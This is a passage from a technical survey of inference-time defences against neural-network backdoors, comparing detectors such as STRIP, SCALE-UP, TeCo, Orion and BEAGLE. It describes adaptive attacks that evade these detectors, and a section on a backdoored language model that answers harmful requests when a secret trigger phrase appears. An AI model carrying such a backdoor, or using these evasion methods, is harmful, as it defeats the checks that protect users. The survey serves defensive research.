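L(x*, t) + λ₁E(t | x*) + λ₂|m|.

Here L is the original network's loss on the attacker's label t, E(t | x*) is the expert's confidence in that label, and |m| is the sum of the opacities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights the attacker gives to evading the expert and keeping the trigger faint.

Over eight settings of these constants, AUROC averaged 87.0% for a network with a fixed-patch backdoor and 57.6% for one with a blended backdoor. The main comparison of adaptive attacks includes the first average but omits the blended results. An attacker would also choose the best setting rather than an average one. The most evasive trigger for the patch backdoor had 94.5% attack success and reduced AUROC to 57.2%. For the blended backdoor, the most evasive trigger had 96.7% attack success and reduced AUROC to 36.4%. An AUROC below 50% means that triggered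 pictures usually looked less suspicious than clean ones.

Xie and colleagues argue that evading detection requires a more visible trigger. By total opacity, this is true for the patch but not for the blended trigger. Both evasive triggers had a total opacity of about 60, equivalent to covering 60 of the picture's 1,024 pixels. The original patch covered 9 pixels, while the ordinary blended trigger had a total opacity of about 205.

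A similar search might defeat the simple disagreement rule. The attacker could build their own patched network and look for a trigger that works on both that network and the original. Veldanda and colleagues tested an attacker who adds noise to the training pictures and one who uses triggers in sequence, but not one who runs this search.

### Orion: comparing early and late layers

A detector can also look for disagreement inside the original network. *Orion* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attaches small classifiers, called side nets, at equal intervals along the network's layers. Each side net shrinks the layer's output to a 4 × 4 grid and predicts a label with a single fully connected layer. The defender trains the side nets on clean pictures and leaves the original weights unchanged.

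The method relies on backdoors taking effect mainly in the deeper layers. For a stop sign with a sticker, the early side nets might predict "stop" while the final layer predicts "speed limit". On an easy clean picture, all the predictions should be similar.

Let F₁ to Fₙ₋₁ be the side nets' predicted probabilities and Fₙ the network's final ones. The score is a weighted sum of three quantities:

- Consistency: Σ‖Fᵢ − Fₙ‖₁, the total difference between the side nets' predictions and the final prediction.
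- Stability: Σ[1 − cos(Fᵢ, Fᵢ₊₁)], which rises when the prediction changes direction between one output and the next.
- Determinacy: the sum of the highest probabilities from those side nets whose label differs from the final one.

The weights are 1, 2 and 6 in that order. Determinacy helps distinguish triggered pictures from difficult clean ones, which early side nets tend to misclassify. According to Huang and colleagues, early side nets usually make these mistakes with low confidence, but can be confident about the true class of a triggered picture.

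Orion's results are F1-scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that carry a trigger) and recall (the share of triggered inputs that the method flags). With 1% of the training data as clean pictures, Orion scored 96–99% on CIFAR-10 and 89–98% on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, it scored 96.1% against a backdoor designed to make triggered pictures resemble clean ones in the network's internal features, while none of three earlier detectors scored above 11%. Orion needs some clean data, and with only 50 clean pictures it flagged 33.4% of pictures with a fixed patch.

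Orion takes less computation than a second full network. In one network with 15.3 million weights, the side nets added about 0.2 million, and detection took 1.7 milliseconds per picture. A vote among the side nets that disagree with the final output can also provide a corrected label. This recovered the true label for about 80% of pictures with patch, blend or warp triggers, but for only 20% with the backdoor that works on a single class.

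Huang and colleagues tested an attack that trains the network and a set of side nets together, so that triggered pictures produce consistent predictions. Orion's F1-score was 6.7% with the attacker's side nets and 97.2% with side nets the defender trained on separate clean data. Private data didn't protect BaDExpert in the same way. Xie and colleagues found that attacks worked about as well with the attacker's copy of the expert as with the defender's. The difference may come more from the attacks than from the defences. Huang and colleagues' attacker trained against one set of side nets, and training against many different sets might transfer better.

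Later detectors follow an input's path through the layers in more detail. They build on TED, which tracks how the input's relation to clean examples changes from layer to layer. *TED-LaST* (2025) gives more weight to informative layers to catch attacks that imitate the path of clean inputs. *TED++* (2025) is designed for defenders who have as few as two clean images per class.

### False alarms from hard and unfamiliar pictures

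Difficult clean pictures remain a problem for Orion despite its three-part score. Its threshold lets 95% of the clean reference pictures pass, so about 5% of clean inputs should cause false alarms. The actual false-alarm rate, calculated from the published precision and recall on 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures, was 2% or less for five of the six attacks on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the networks classified fewer than half of clean pictures correctly, it was about 4% for patches, 8% for blends and 10% for warps.

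If 4% of pictures were triggered, the last of these rates would mean that only about 24% of the quarantined pictures were triggered. The published precision of 88% comes from a test in which half of the pictures were triggered, so a defender shouldn't expect the same precision in use.

The choice of reference pictures can also make a threshold too optimistic. Xie and colleagues suggest setting BaDExpert's threshold from its scores on the clean set, but they also used that set to train the expert and the patched network, so its scores are likely to look cleaner than those of new pictures. It would be safer to use held-out pictures or, as Xie and colleagues also suggest, recent inputs that a person has inspected. With one fixed threshold for all attacks, they kept attack success below 20%, but clean accuracy fell by up to 5 percentage points.

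Conditions can also change after release. Rain, a new camera or a redesigned sign may affect the original and patched networks differently and increase their disagreements. If such a change raised d in the sunglasses example from 3.71% to 8%, the alarm rate would rise by about as much as under an attack with a triggered share of 7%. The experiments give little evidence about this because their clean test pictures come from the same datasets as the defender's clean set. Xie and colleagues did add noise and other alterations to the pictures when measuring AUROC, but this is only a mild test of changed conditions.

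False alarms will eventually fill the quarantine even if nobody attacks. With d at 3.71%, the defender collects 200 clean pictures after about 5,400 inputs, and *NNoculation* would then start a repair. *Lie Detector* (2025) compares two networks to decide whether one has a backdoor, which could help the defender avoid unnecessary repairs. One criterion is that fine-tuning reduces attack success by more than 20%, but measuring that requires triggered pictures or a good guess at the trigger.

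A person could inspect a sample of the quarantined images before each repair. Stickers on most of the signs would suggest an attack, while rain in most of the images would suggest a change in the weather. Inspection is less reliable for warped images, which people often mistake for genuine ones.

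## Flagging inputs by perturbing them, with one network

A defender can also look for triggers without training a second network, by altering each incoming picture and checking how the original network's prediction changes. When a stop sign carries a trigger sticker, the prediction depends mostly on the sticker, so an alteration that would change the label of an ordinary sign may leave the attacker's label in place or change it in an unusual way.

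### STRIP: blending the input with clean pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, mix the incoming picture with clean ones. If the sticker still decides the answer after mixing, the network stays sure of "speed limit" whatever the other picture shows. The procedure is:

1. Draw N clean pictures at random from a held-out set and blend each one with the incoming picture.
2. Run the N blends through the network and record the probability it gives to each class.
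3. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities and take the average.
4. Flag the input if the average is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures how unsure the network is. If it gives blend n the probabilities y₁ to y_M for the M classes, then

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ and H = (H₁ + … + H_N) / N.

Hₙ is 0 when the network is certain and log₂ M when it gives every class the same probability. Here is an invented example with two blends and three classes:

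| Input | Blend | "Stop" | "Speed limit" | "Yield" | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean stop sign | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Clean stop sign | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Stop sign with sticker | 1 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Stop sign with sticker | 2 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The averages are 1.16 for the clean sign and 0.02 for the sign with the sticker. Gao and colleagues' threshold for traffic signs was 0.081 at a 1% false-alarm rate, which would flag only the sign with the sticker.

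STRIP's score averages the entropy of the network's prediction for each blend. It doesn't compare labels across blends, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the network gave "stop" a probability of 1 for one blend and "yield" a probability of 1 for the next, the average entropy would be 0 and STRIP would flag the picture. The method works because the network usually spreads its probability over several classes when given a blend of two clean pictures.

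The defender sets the threshold from clean pictures alone, by fitting a normal distribution to their entropies and choosing a low percentile. On CIFAR-10, clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was 0.28. At that rate, STRIP caught every triggered picture for two CIFAR-10 triggers and one traffic-sign trigger. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square, despite the paper's claim that misses always stayed below 1%. Trigger size made little difference, since STRIP also caught pictures with a faint cartoon cat blended over the whole image.

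STRIP assumes that the trigger leads to one label whatever else the picture shows. An all-to-all attack breaks this assumption because the trigger shifts each digit to a different label, so blending a triggered 3 with a 7 makes the network's prediction uncertain. When Veldanda and colleagues allowed 5% false alarms, STRIP missed 98.39% of triggered digits in an all-to-all attack, more than the 95% that flagging 5% of inputs at random would have missed. In the sunglasses attack, it missed 7.6% of triggered faces.

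STRIP can also fail when a backdoor has only one target label. It missed 98.34% of traffic signs with a colour filter and 90.28% of those with a sticky note. Detection also requires the trigger to dominate the prediction after the image is blended with another. Blending with an unfiltered image dilutes a colour filter, which probably explains why STRIP missed it. The sticky note is harder to explain, since STRIP caught other small patches, but its varying position may have made the network respond to it less reliably.

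Input-dependent triggers are a problem for a similar reason. Each one works only on the picture it was made for, and blending changes that picture. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured an AUROC of 28.3% for STRIP against this attack on CIFAR-10, much worse than random guessing. But the result depends on the architecture. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, AUROC was 42.1% with a convolutional network and 94.4% with a transformer.

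An attacker can also target STRIP directly. Gao and colleagues blended triggered pictures with clean ones, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and clean and triggered inputs had similar entropies. They point out that the defender would notice something wrong with the network, because clean entropies rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. But this wouldn't show the defender which inputs carry the trigger.

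### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

STRIP needs the network's probabilities, which a company selling predictions over the internet may not provide. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, use only the predicted label. They multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above the maximum, and classify the five brightened copies. With C(x) as the label of picture x and S as the set of multipliers, the score is

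SPC(x) = (number of multipliers n in S for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / |S|.

If four of the five copies keep the original label, the score is 0.8. A high score is suspicious, because brightening usually changes the label of a clean picture but not of a triggered one.

The basic version needs no clean data. Pictures from some classes keep their predicted labels under brightening more often than pictures from others, so a second version uses 100 clean pictures per class to adjust the score for the predicted class. The adjustment raised average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 92.8% to 93.3%. It may be more useful in practice than this gain suggests, because the unadjusted score has only six possible values, which leaves the defender few thresholds to choose from.

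SCALE-UP did much better than STRIP on triggers that cover the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, its basic version had an AUROC of 91.8% for warping and 94.5% for an invisible trigger that differs from picture to picture, compared with 47.5% and 49.8% for STRIP. It scored 97.1% on a backdoor that works only on pictures from one class, compared with 61.7% for STRIP.

The method assumes that the network has learned the trigger so strongly that brightening a picture doesn't disrupt its response to the trigger. Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, as the number of poisoned training pictures approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks poison a much smaller share of the data, but in a test with only 0.4% poisoned, AUROC was still above 95% for triggered pictures that fooled the network.

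*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a more practical weakness, the cut-off at the maximum pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so multiplying by 3 turns everything from 85 upwards into 255. A white patch on a fairly bright background therefore disappears in the first copy, and the network stops giving the attacker's label. A clean picture of only black and white pixels doesn't change, so it keeps its label and causes a false alarm.

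Guo and colleagues also found that SCALE-UP may fail on simple datasets, such as handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They suggest that networks learn the clean pictures in these datasets so thoroughly that brightening doesn't change their labels either. This is a serious limitation for the stop-sign example.

An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can train the network to label triggered pictures correctly when they are brightened. This reduced AUROC to 46.7% for a patch trigger. A small amount of random noise disabled the resulting backdoor but hardly affected an ordinary one. Noise is a poor replacement for brightening in the detector, however. When Guo and colleagues added noise instead of multiplying the pixels, AUROC fell to 49.7% for warping and 42.1% for the invisible trigger.

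### TeCo: comparing many kinds of damage

A trigger may survive one kind of alteration and not another. TeCo, a method by Liu and colleagues, measures this difference by applying 15 kinds of damage to each picture, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level that changes the label, or 6 if no level does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score is suspicious.

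This invented example uses four kinds of damage instead of 15. A clean stop sign might lose its label at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3, for a standard deviation of 0.43. On a sign with a sticker, blur might destroy the sticker at level 1 and noise at level 2, while fog and a change of contrast never do. The levels are then 1, 2, 6 and 6, and the standard deviation is 2.28.

TeCo needs only the network's predicted labels and can run without clean data. Its AUROC averaged 94.3% across five datasets, four architectures and seven attacks. It relies heavily on using varied types of damage, as AUROC was only 78.0% with noise alone, 66.1% with blur and 63.7% with weather effects. Against all-to-all attacks on traffic signs, it averaged 77.5%, much better than STRIP's 39.3% but well below its usual level.

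A defender with no clean data has to guess the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 1, Liu and colleagues correctly classified about 79% of inputs on test sets where about half the inputs contained a trigger. Estimating the threshold from ten clean images raised this to about 90% for convolutional networks.

Even with the best threshold for each attack, TeCo wrongly flagged about 12% of clean CIFAR-10 images with one common architecture, while catching about 97% of triggered ones. If 4% of all inputs carried a trigger, only a quarter of the quarantined inputs would carry one, which is at the bottom of the range for the two-network rule in the sunglasses case.

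The threshold may also stop working after a repair. When Liu and colleagues applied thresholds from backdoored traffic-sign networks to one without a backdoor, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean pictures. They suggest using this high rate to test whether a network has a backdoor. A defender who repairs the network and leaves the detector running has to reset the threshold, or false alarms could fill the quarantine within a few hundred inputs.

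TeCo assumes that triggers resist some kinds of damage better than others. A trigger that survived all 15 kinds at every severity level would score 6 on each, giving a standard deviation of 0, and TeCo would classify the input as clean. Adding damaged pictures to the training data was not enough to produce such a trigger. TeCo's average AUROC for three attacks on traffic signs was still 90.2%.

A more direct attack trains the network to respond to damage in the same way whether or not the trigger is present. Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker loses too much by doing this. That was true for a patch trigger, where attack success fell from 95% to between 30% and 74%. But their invisible, picture-specific trigger is a counterexample, because at one setting AUROC fell from 86.8% to 59.1%, while attack success fell only from 97.2% to 91.7% and clean accuracy from 92.7% to 89.8%. The same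 attack was much less effective at avoiding detection on two other datasets, where AUROC stayed at about 91%.

Detection also depends on the network's architecture. AUROC for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 was 91.1% with a convolutional network but 68.2% with a small transformer-based one. In *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, Guan, Liang and He (2023) found that TeCo couldn't reliably detect triggered images on the VGG architecture.

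### IBD-PSC: amplifying the network instead of the picture

Pixel values have a maximum, but a network's weights don't. Hou and colleagues therefore leave the picture alone and amplify parts of the network. They use its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. Such a layer turns a signal a into

b = γ(a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, ε is a tiny constant, and γ and β are learned in training. Multiplying γ and β by 1.5 multiplies the layer's output by 1.5.

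The defender makes several amplified copies of the network. The first copy amplifies the last few layers, and each later copy also amplifies layers closer to the input. The defender chooses how many layers to amplify by measuring how far accuracy falls on a small set of clean pictures. When an input arrives, the defender takes the original network's label, averages the amplified copies' confidence in that label, and treats the input as suspicious if the average is high.

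Hou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, a warping trigger and one based on spatial transformations. As they amplified more layers, the network's confidence fell for clean pictures but stayed almost constant for triggered ones. In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell at nearly the same rate for both.

They also prove a theorem that helps explain this. Under certain assumptions about how the signals are distributed, a backdoored network assigns any input to the attacker's target class once the signal at some layer is large enough. Amplifying the signal therefore pushes a clean stop sign towards "speed limit", while a stop sign with a sticker already has that label and keeps it.

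The same reasoning suggests that genuine speed-limit signs could cause false alarms, since they would keep their label too. Hou and colleagues report that IBD-PSC works against 13 attacks and resists adaptive ones, but it might fail against an all-to-all attack. The theorem concerns a backdoor with one target class, and an all-to-all attack has no single class for the amplified signals to move towards.

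The defender needs the network's weights, and the network needs batch normalisation, which most vision transformers don't use.

### What each test costs

In their main tests of STRIP, Gao and colleagues ran 100 blended copies of each input through the network, and on traffic signs about 10 were enough to separate every clean input from every triggered one. They used 1,000 only to illustrate the idea on handwritten digits. Their paper therefore doesn't support Veldanda and colleagues' claim that STRIP runs 1,000 images through the network for each input and so reduces throughput 1,000-fold.

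With 10 blends, STRIP added 6.125 milliseconds to the 4.63 milliseconds of an ordinary prediction, for a total of about 2.3 times the original time. Gao and colleagues report 1.32, which is the added time divided by the original time.

The delay is this short because a graphics processor can classify ten small pictures together almost as quickly as one. A server already running at full capacity has no idle processing power for the extra predictions. With 10 blends, it would make 11 predictions per input instead of one, so throughput could fall by up to a factor of 11, or 101 with 100 blends. Both factors are far below 1,000, but they would still be large slowdowns for a busy service.

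| Method | Access to the network | Clean pictures | Extra predictions per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP | Class probabilities | A held-out set for blending and setting the threshold | 10 to 100 |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | None, or 100 per class | 5 |
| TeCo | Labels | None, or a few for the threshold | Up to 75 |
| IBD-PSC | Weights | A few for choosing the layers | 1 per amplified copy |
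| Two-network disagreement | Weights | Enough to retrain a copy | 1 |
| BaDExpert | Weights | Enough to train two copies | 2 |

Guo and colleagues measured a delay of only about 5% for SCALE-UP, again by classifying all the copies together. TeCo can save computation by stopping each kind of damage as soon as the label changes, but it then has to wait for each prediction before making the next copy. Using only the mildest level of damage reduces the maximum to 15 predictions, and on CIFAR-10 this hardly changed AUROC. IBD-PSC may need less computation than the table suggests, because its copies share their early layers with the original, so the defender needs to run those layers only once.

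### Choosing between these tests and a second network

A customer who can only send pictures to somebody else's classifier can't make a patched copy of it, so SCALE-UP and TeCo are the realistic options. SCALE-UP needs far fewer queries, but a customer classifying traffic signs would do better with TeCo.

A defender who plans to repair the network already needs its weights and some clean pictures, which are enough for a two-network comparison. The comparison adds only one prediction per input and provides a second label to return, whereas STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo only flag the input. It is also the better choice against all-to-all attacks. On the digits where STRIP missed 98.39% of triggered inputs, the patched network in *NNoculation* had an attack success rate of 0%, so the two networks would give different labels for nearly every successful attack.

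Perturbation tests are more useful when patching has failed or there are too few clean pictures to attempt it. They don't require any of the backdoor to have been removed, and STRIP and SCALE-UP work better when the backdoor is strong. But Abbasi and colleagues warn that attackers can evade such tests with triggers that depend on the input or are built to withstand transformations, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove that nobody is attacking.

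The defender can also combine the two approaches by running STRIP only on inputs that the two networks have disagreed on. In the sunglasses case with a triggered share of 1%, disagreement alone gives a quarantine that is 8–15% triggered. If STRIP's errors were independent of the disagreements, screening the quarantine at STRIP's 5% false-alarm rate would raise this to about 60–77%, but would lose 7.6% of the triggered pictures. The screening can run in the background, so it doesn't delay answers. With an all-to-all trigger, however, the same screening could remove 98% of the triggered pictures, so the defender should set rejected pictures aside instead of deleting them.

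## Learning the trigger from flagged inputs to make repair data

Suppose the quarantine holds 200 pictures of traffic signs, many of them with the same yellow sticker. The defender needs correctly labeled pictures with the trigger to teach the network that a stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign. Nobody has supplied the true labels for the quarantined pictures, so the defender can't retrain the network on them yet. The quarantine also has no pictures of the same signs without the sticker, so the defender can't isolate the trigger by comparing two versions.

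The patched network's labels are a poor substitute for true ones. They may be right for most triggered pictures, but they are usually wrong for false alarms. In the sunglasses case, the original network misclassifies 2.11% of clean faces. Even if the patched network got all of those right, its lower overall accuracy means it would misclassify another 5.82% that the original gets right. It therefore mislabels at least 73% of the clean faces on which the two networks disagree, and when few inputs contain the trigger, those faces make up most of the quarantine.

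A person could label 200 traffic signs by hand, but labelling faces from a list of 1,283 people would take much longer, and 200 pictures would leave out most of those people.

Veldanda and colleagues train a trigger generator, a model that adds the attacker's trigger to clean images. They run it on the validation images, whose labels they already have, so they don't need to label the quarantined inputs. If the generator adds a sticker to a clean stop sign, the correct label is still "stop".

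### Subtracting average images

A simpler way to find the trigger is to average the quarantined pictures and subtract the average clean picture. If the trigger adds a fixed pattern t to every picture, and a fraction π of the quarantine carries it, then

average of quarantine − average of clean pictures ≈ πt.

In an example with invented numbers, a sticker changes the pixels under it by 100 brightness levels, 40% of the quarantined pictures contain it, and each pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 60 levels across pictures. The subtraction then leaves a difference of 40 levels where the sticker was. With 200 quarantined and 500 clean pictures, chance alone produces differences of about 5 levels, so the sticker is easy to see. But if the attacker spreads the stickers evenly over 50 separate places, the difference at each place is only 0.8 levels, which is too small to distinguish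 from chance.

Subtraction also fails for triggers that change each picture differently. A filter that raises contrast makes bright pixels brighter and dark pixels darker, and these changes can cancel in the average. A slight warp moves edges and other fine details, which averaging blurs.

Veldanda and colleagues found that this method worked for additive triggers in a fixed place but poorly for triggers that moved around. They switched to CycleGAN, an existing method that translates images from one style to another without matched pairs, such as turning summer photographs into winter ones.

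### How CycleGAN adds a trigger

CycleGAN works with two sets of images, called domains. Here, domain X is the clean validation pictures and domain Y is the quarantine. The method trains four networks:

- Generator G turns pictures from X into pictures like those in Y, so it should add the trigger.
- Generator F turns pictures from Y into pictures like those in X, so it should remove the trigger.
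- Discriminator D_Y estimates the probability that a picture really comes from the quarantine rather than from G.
- Discriminator D_X estimates the probability that a picture is a real clean picture rather than an output of F.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A collaborative deep learning microservice for backdoor defenses in Industrial IoT networks*, use the same method and write the adversarial loss for G and D_Y as

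L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y[log D_Y(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))],

where E_y is the average over quarantined pictures and E_x the average over clean ones. Training adjusts D_Y to raise this value and G to lower it. If D_Y gives real quarantined pictures a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the value is −0.21. If it can't tell them apart and gives both 0.5, the value is −1.39. F and D_X have an adversarial loss of the same form.

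These losses don't protect the labels. G could turn every clean picture into the same realistic yield sign with a sticker, and the label "stop" would then be wrong. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss:

L_cyc(G, F) = E_x‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E_y‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁.

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The first term is low only if F can recover the clean picture after G has added the trigger. F couldn't recover a stop sign from a yield sign that looked the same for every input, so G has to keep the information in the original picture. The easiest way to do that is to leave most of the picture alone. The complete loss is

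L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λL_cyc,

where λ sets the importance of the cycle loss. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a clean picture x and a quarantined picture y, which need not show the same kind of sign.
2. Generate G(x) and F(y).
3. Adjust the discriminators to separate the real pictures from the generated ones.
4. Convert the generated pictures back, giving F(G(x)) and G(F(y)), and compare them with x and y.
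5. Adjust the generators to lower the complete loss.

The cycle loss encourages G to preserve the sign but doesn't guarantee it. G could swap stop signs and yield signs, with F reversing the swap, and the cycle loss would still be zero. The loss is also hard to satisfy for some triggers. When F removes a sticker that could have been anywhere, G can't reliably put it back in the same place unless F leaves a trace in the picture. Sunglasses hide a person's eyes, so F can't restore them exactly. The defender should look at a sample of the generated pictures before using them.

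Veldanda and colleagues start training once the quarantine contains 200 pictures, and use 500 clean ones for the other domain. They train all four networks from scratch for 200 passes through the data. The learning rate stays at 0.0002 for the first 100 passes, then falls steadily to zero. Training took about five hours on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. It doesn't slow down the classifier, because it runs in the background while the two deployed networks keep classifying and flagging inputs. During those five hours, however, the attacker can keep using any trigger that still works on the patched network.

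### How many triggered pictures the generator needs

For the sunglasses attack, Veldanda and colleagues trained generators on quarantines collected when different shares of the inputs were triggered. The generators first inserted the sunglasses well when 6% of inputs were triggered, and did so more reliably at higher shares. By the purity formula, a quarantine of 200 faces contains about 69 to 105 triggered faces when the share is 6%, and about 29 to 53 when it is 2%.

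The repair itself already worked at shares just above 4%, so a generator whose output looks imperfect can evidently still produce useful repair data.

Clean pictures in the quarantine mostly dilute the repair data. If 85% of domain Y is clean, G can match most of it by returning its input unchanged, which also keeps the cycle loss at zero. The resulting picture has no trigger, but its label is correct because it comes from the validation set. Retraining on it does no harm, but teaches the network nothing about the trigger. The false alarms may also share features such as darkness or blur, and G may learn to add those too.

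An uneven mix of classes could do more damage. An attacker who only cares about stop signs will fill the quarantine with stop signs, and G can then lower its adversarial loss by making other signs look like stop signs. The cycle loss discourages this, but Veldanda and colleagues don't report testing it. The defender could reduce the risk by choosing clean pictures whose mix of classes matches the patched network's predictions for the quarantine.

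The generated trigger matched the real one more closely with 1,000 pictures in each domain than with 200. Veldanda and colleagues still chose 200, because a larger quarantine takes longer to collect and retraining doesn't need an exact copy of the trigger.

They argue that CycleGAN could in theory learn any way of adding a trigger, given a large enough network and enough data. Their attack success rates support this mainly for objects and marks placed on the picture. Repair with generated pictures lowered the rate to 0% for sunglasses and for a red square on ImageNet, where the first stage had left much of the backdoor in place. For warped digits and traffic signs, the first stage had already lowered the rate to 0%, so the final 0% doesn't show whether the generator learned the warp. For the photo filter, the rate only fell from 3.28% to 3.24%.

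### CoDefend: flagging on the device, training on a server

Training a CycleGAN is too slow on a small camera or sensor, so CoDefend, a system proposed by Liu, Chen and colleagues, divides the work between the device and a nearby server. The device checks its inputs with STRIP, the blending test. If STRIP finds triggered inputs, the device sends them to the server along with some clean pictures, and the server trains the CycleGAN and repairs the classifier.

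In the tests, the device checked 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures, with 100 blends for each. This took up to 90 seconds on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5 processor, which is more powerful than a typical small device. The server then trained the CycleGAN on 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures. Across six combinations of dataset and trigger, attack success fell from 100% to between 1.66% and 3.47%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.11 percentage points. With two triggers for the same target label, attack success after repair was below 5%.

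Training the generator was easier here than in *NNoculation* because the training set was larger and almost pure. STRIP wrongly flagged at most 1.6% of clean pictures and missed at most 1.2% of triggered ones. Even if only 4% of inputs carried a trigger, these error rates would give a quarantine that was 72% to 98% triggered, compared with 25% to 42% for the two-network rule in the sunglasses case. But STRIP missed nearly all triggered inputs in the photo-filter and all-to-all attacks, which would leave CoDefend with almost nothing to train on. Liu, Chen and colleagues also say that CoDefend is less effective when the trigger works only on certain classes.

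They also claim a speed advantage over *NNoculation*, which needs more than ten minutes to train its patched network before it can flag anything. That advantage lasts for only about 6,700 inputs, because STRIP takes 90 seconds per 1,000 inputs and has used ten minutes by then. After that, the two-network rule is faster, since it needs only one extra prediction per input.

The comparison of the two systems' results also needs a correction, because the 88.27% it lists as CoDefend's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the figure before repair. After repair it was 87.18%, slightly below the 87.52% listed for *NNoculation*. CoDefend's attack success rate was lower, at 2.53% against 9.31% for *NNoculation*.

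A more serious problem arises if the first batch contains no triggers, because the CoDefend user then treats the network as safe and deploys it without involving the server. An attacker could wait until the check is over to use the trigger, so the device would have to keep running STRIP for as long as the classifier is in use.

### BEAGLE: separating ten pictures into image and trigger

A defender who can inspect the quarantine by hand may need far fewer pictures. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses ten triggered pictures and 100 clean ones. It splits each triggered picture into an estimate of the clean image and an estimate of the trigger, and uses each estimate to improve the other.

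It models triggers in two ways. For patches and blends, the triggered picture is

x ⊕ t = (1 − m)x + mt,

where x is the clean picture, t the trigger pattern and m the opacity mask. For filters and warps, each pixel of the triggered picture is a weighted sum of the 3 × 3 block of pixels around the same position in the clean picture, plus a constant. The weights can vary across the picture, which lets this form approximate a warp. The defender tries both forms and keeps the one that works better.

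For the patch form, the method repeats these steps:

1. Start with a rough guess at the trigger and subtract it from the triggered picture. In symbols, this gives (x ⊕ t − mt) / (1 − m).
2. Pass the noisy result through an image generator that already produces realistic pictures, to get a cleaner estimate of the original image.
3. Subtract this estimate from the triggered picture to get a better estimate of the trigger.
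4. Put the two estimates back together and check that they reproduce the triggered picture.
5. Check that the estimated trigger produces the attacker's label on both the estimated clean image and the 100 clean pictures, and that the estimated clean image gets its true label.

Opaque stickers require the realistic image generator. Where m is 1, the formula in step 1 divides zero by zero because the picture contains no information about what was under the sticker, so the generator has to fill in something plausible there.

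Cheng and colleagues compared BEAGLE with Februus, which finds the area of an image that most influences the label, cuts it out and fills the hole. The triggers BEAGLE recovered fooled the network 96% of the time when added to clean images, compared with 45% for Februus. The network correctly labeled all of the clean images BEAGLE recovered and 38% of those from Februus. The second comparison is less informative, because BEAGLE adjusts the recovered images until that same network labels them correctly.

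BEAGLE then stamps the recovered triggers on correctly labelled pictures and retrains the network on them. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the original training data and ten attacks, average attack success fell from 99.3% to 4.8% and clean accuracy from 91.4% to 88.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 28.4%. After BEAGLE's retraining, attack success was highest for a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass (13.6%) and one that changes the style of the whole picture (14.2%).

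Ten pictures are much easier to collect than 200, but BEAGLE also requires the defender to know each picture's true class and the attacker's target label, and to have an image generator suited to the task. Nearly all ten pictures should contain the trigger. Cheng and colleagues report that a few naturally misclassified pictures did little harm, but ten random pictures from a quarantine at a 4% triggered share would include only about three or four triggered ones. BEAGLE therefore suits an analyst who picks out ten clear examples, while CycleGAN suits a system that has to run without an analyst.

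A company with many networks can also use BEAGLE's results from some of them to check the others for similar backdoors. BEAGLE summarises features of the triggers it has recovered, such as their size and position, and steers the search of each network towards triggers with those features. This helps only with familiar kinds of attack. In a test on warp backdoors, a search based on warp triggers classified 93% of networks correctly, while searches based on patches and filters got 50% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

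### Patcher: one reported failure in a language model

In text, a single example can be enough to learn the trigger. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain a secret phrase. A user reports one prompt and the unsafe response to it. The method scores each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt by how strongly the probability of that response depends on it, using the gradient with respect to the token's numerical representation. It then splits the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring one as the trigger.

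The defender inserts the trigger tokens into other harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse the resulting prompts, while penalising changes to its behaviour on ordinary ones. Labelling is easy because every harmful prompt should be refused. The trigger is also easy to copy into new prompts because it is a fixed phrase.

Between 81% and 91% of the selected tokens belonged to the trigger. On one model, Llama-3.1-8B, repair lowered attack success from 91–99% to at most 5% across five attacks and four datasets. However, four of the five attacks used the same phrase, "Current year: 2026", so the results give little evidence about other triggers.

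### Searching for the trigger without captured inputs

Trigger inversion needs no triggered inputs at all, so a defender can use it before release. The standard method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). For each possible target label y_t, it looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that minimise

ℓ(y_t, f((1 − m)x + mΔ)) + λ|m|

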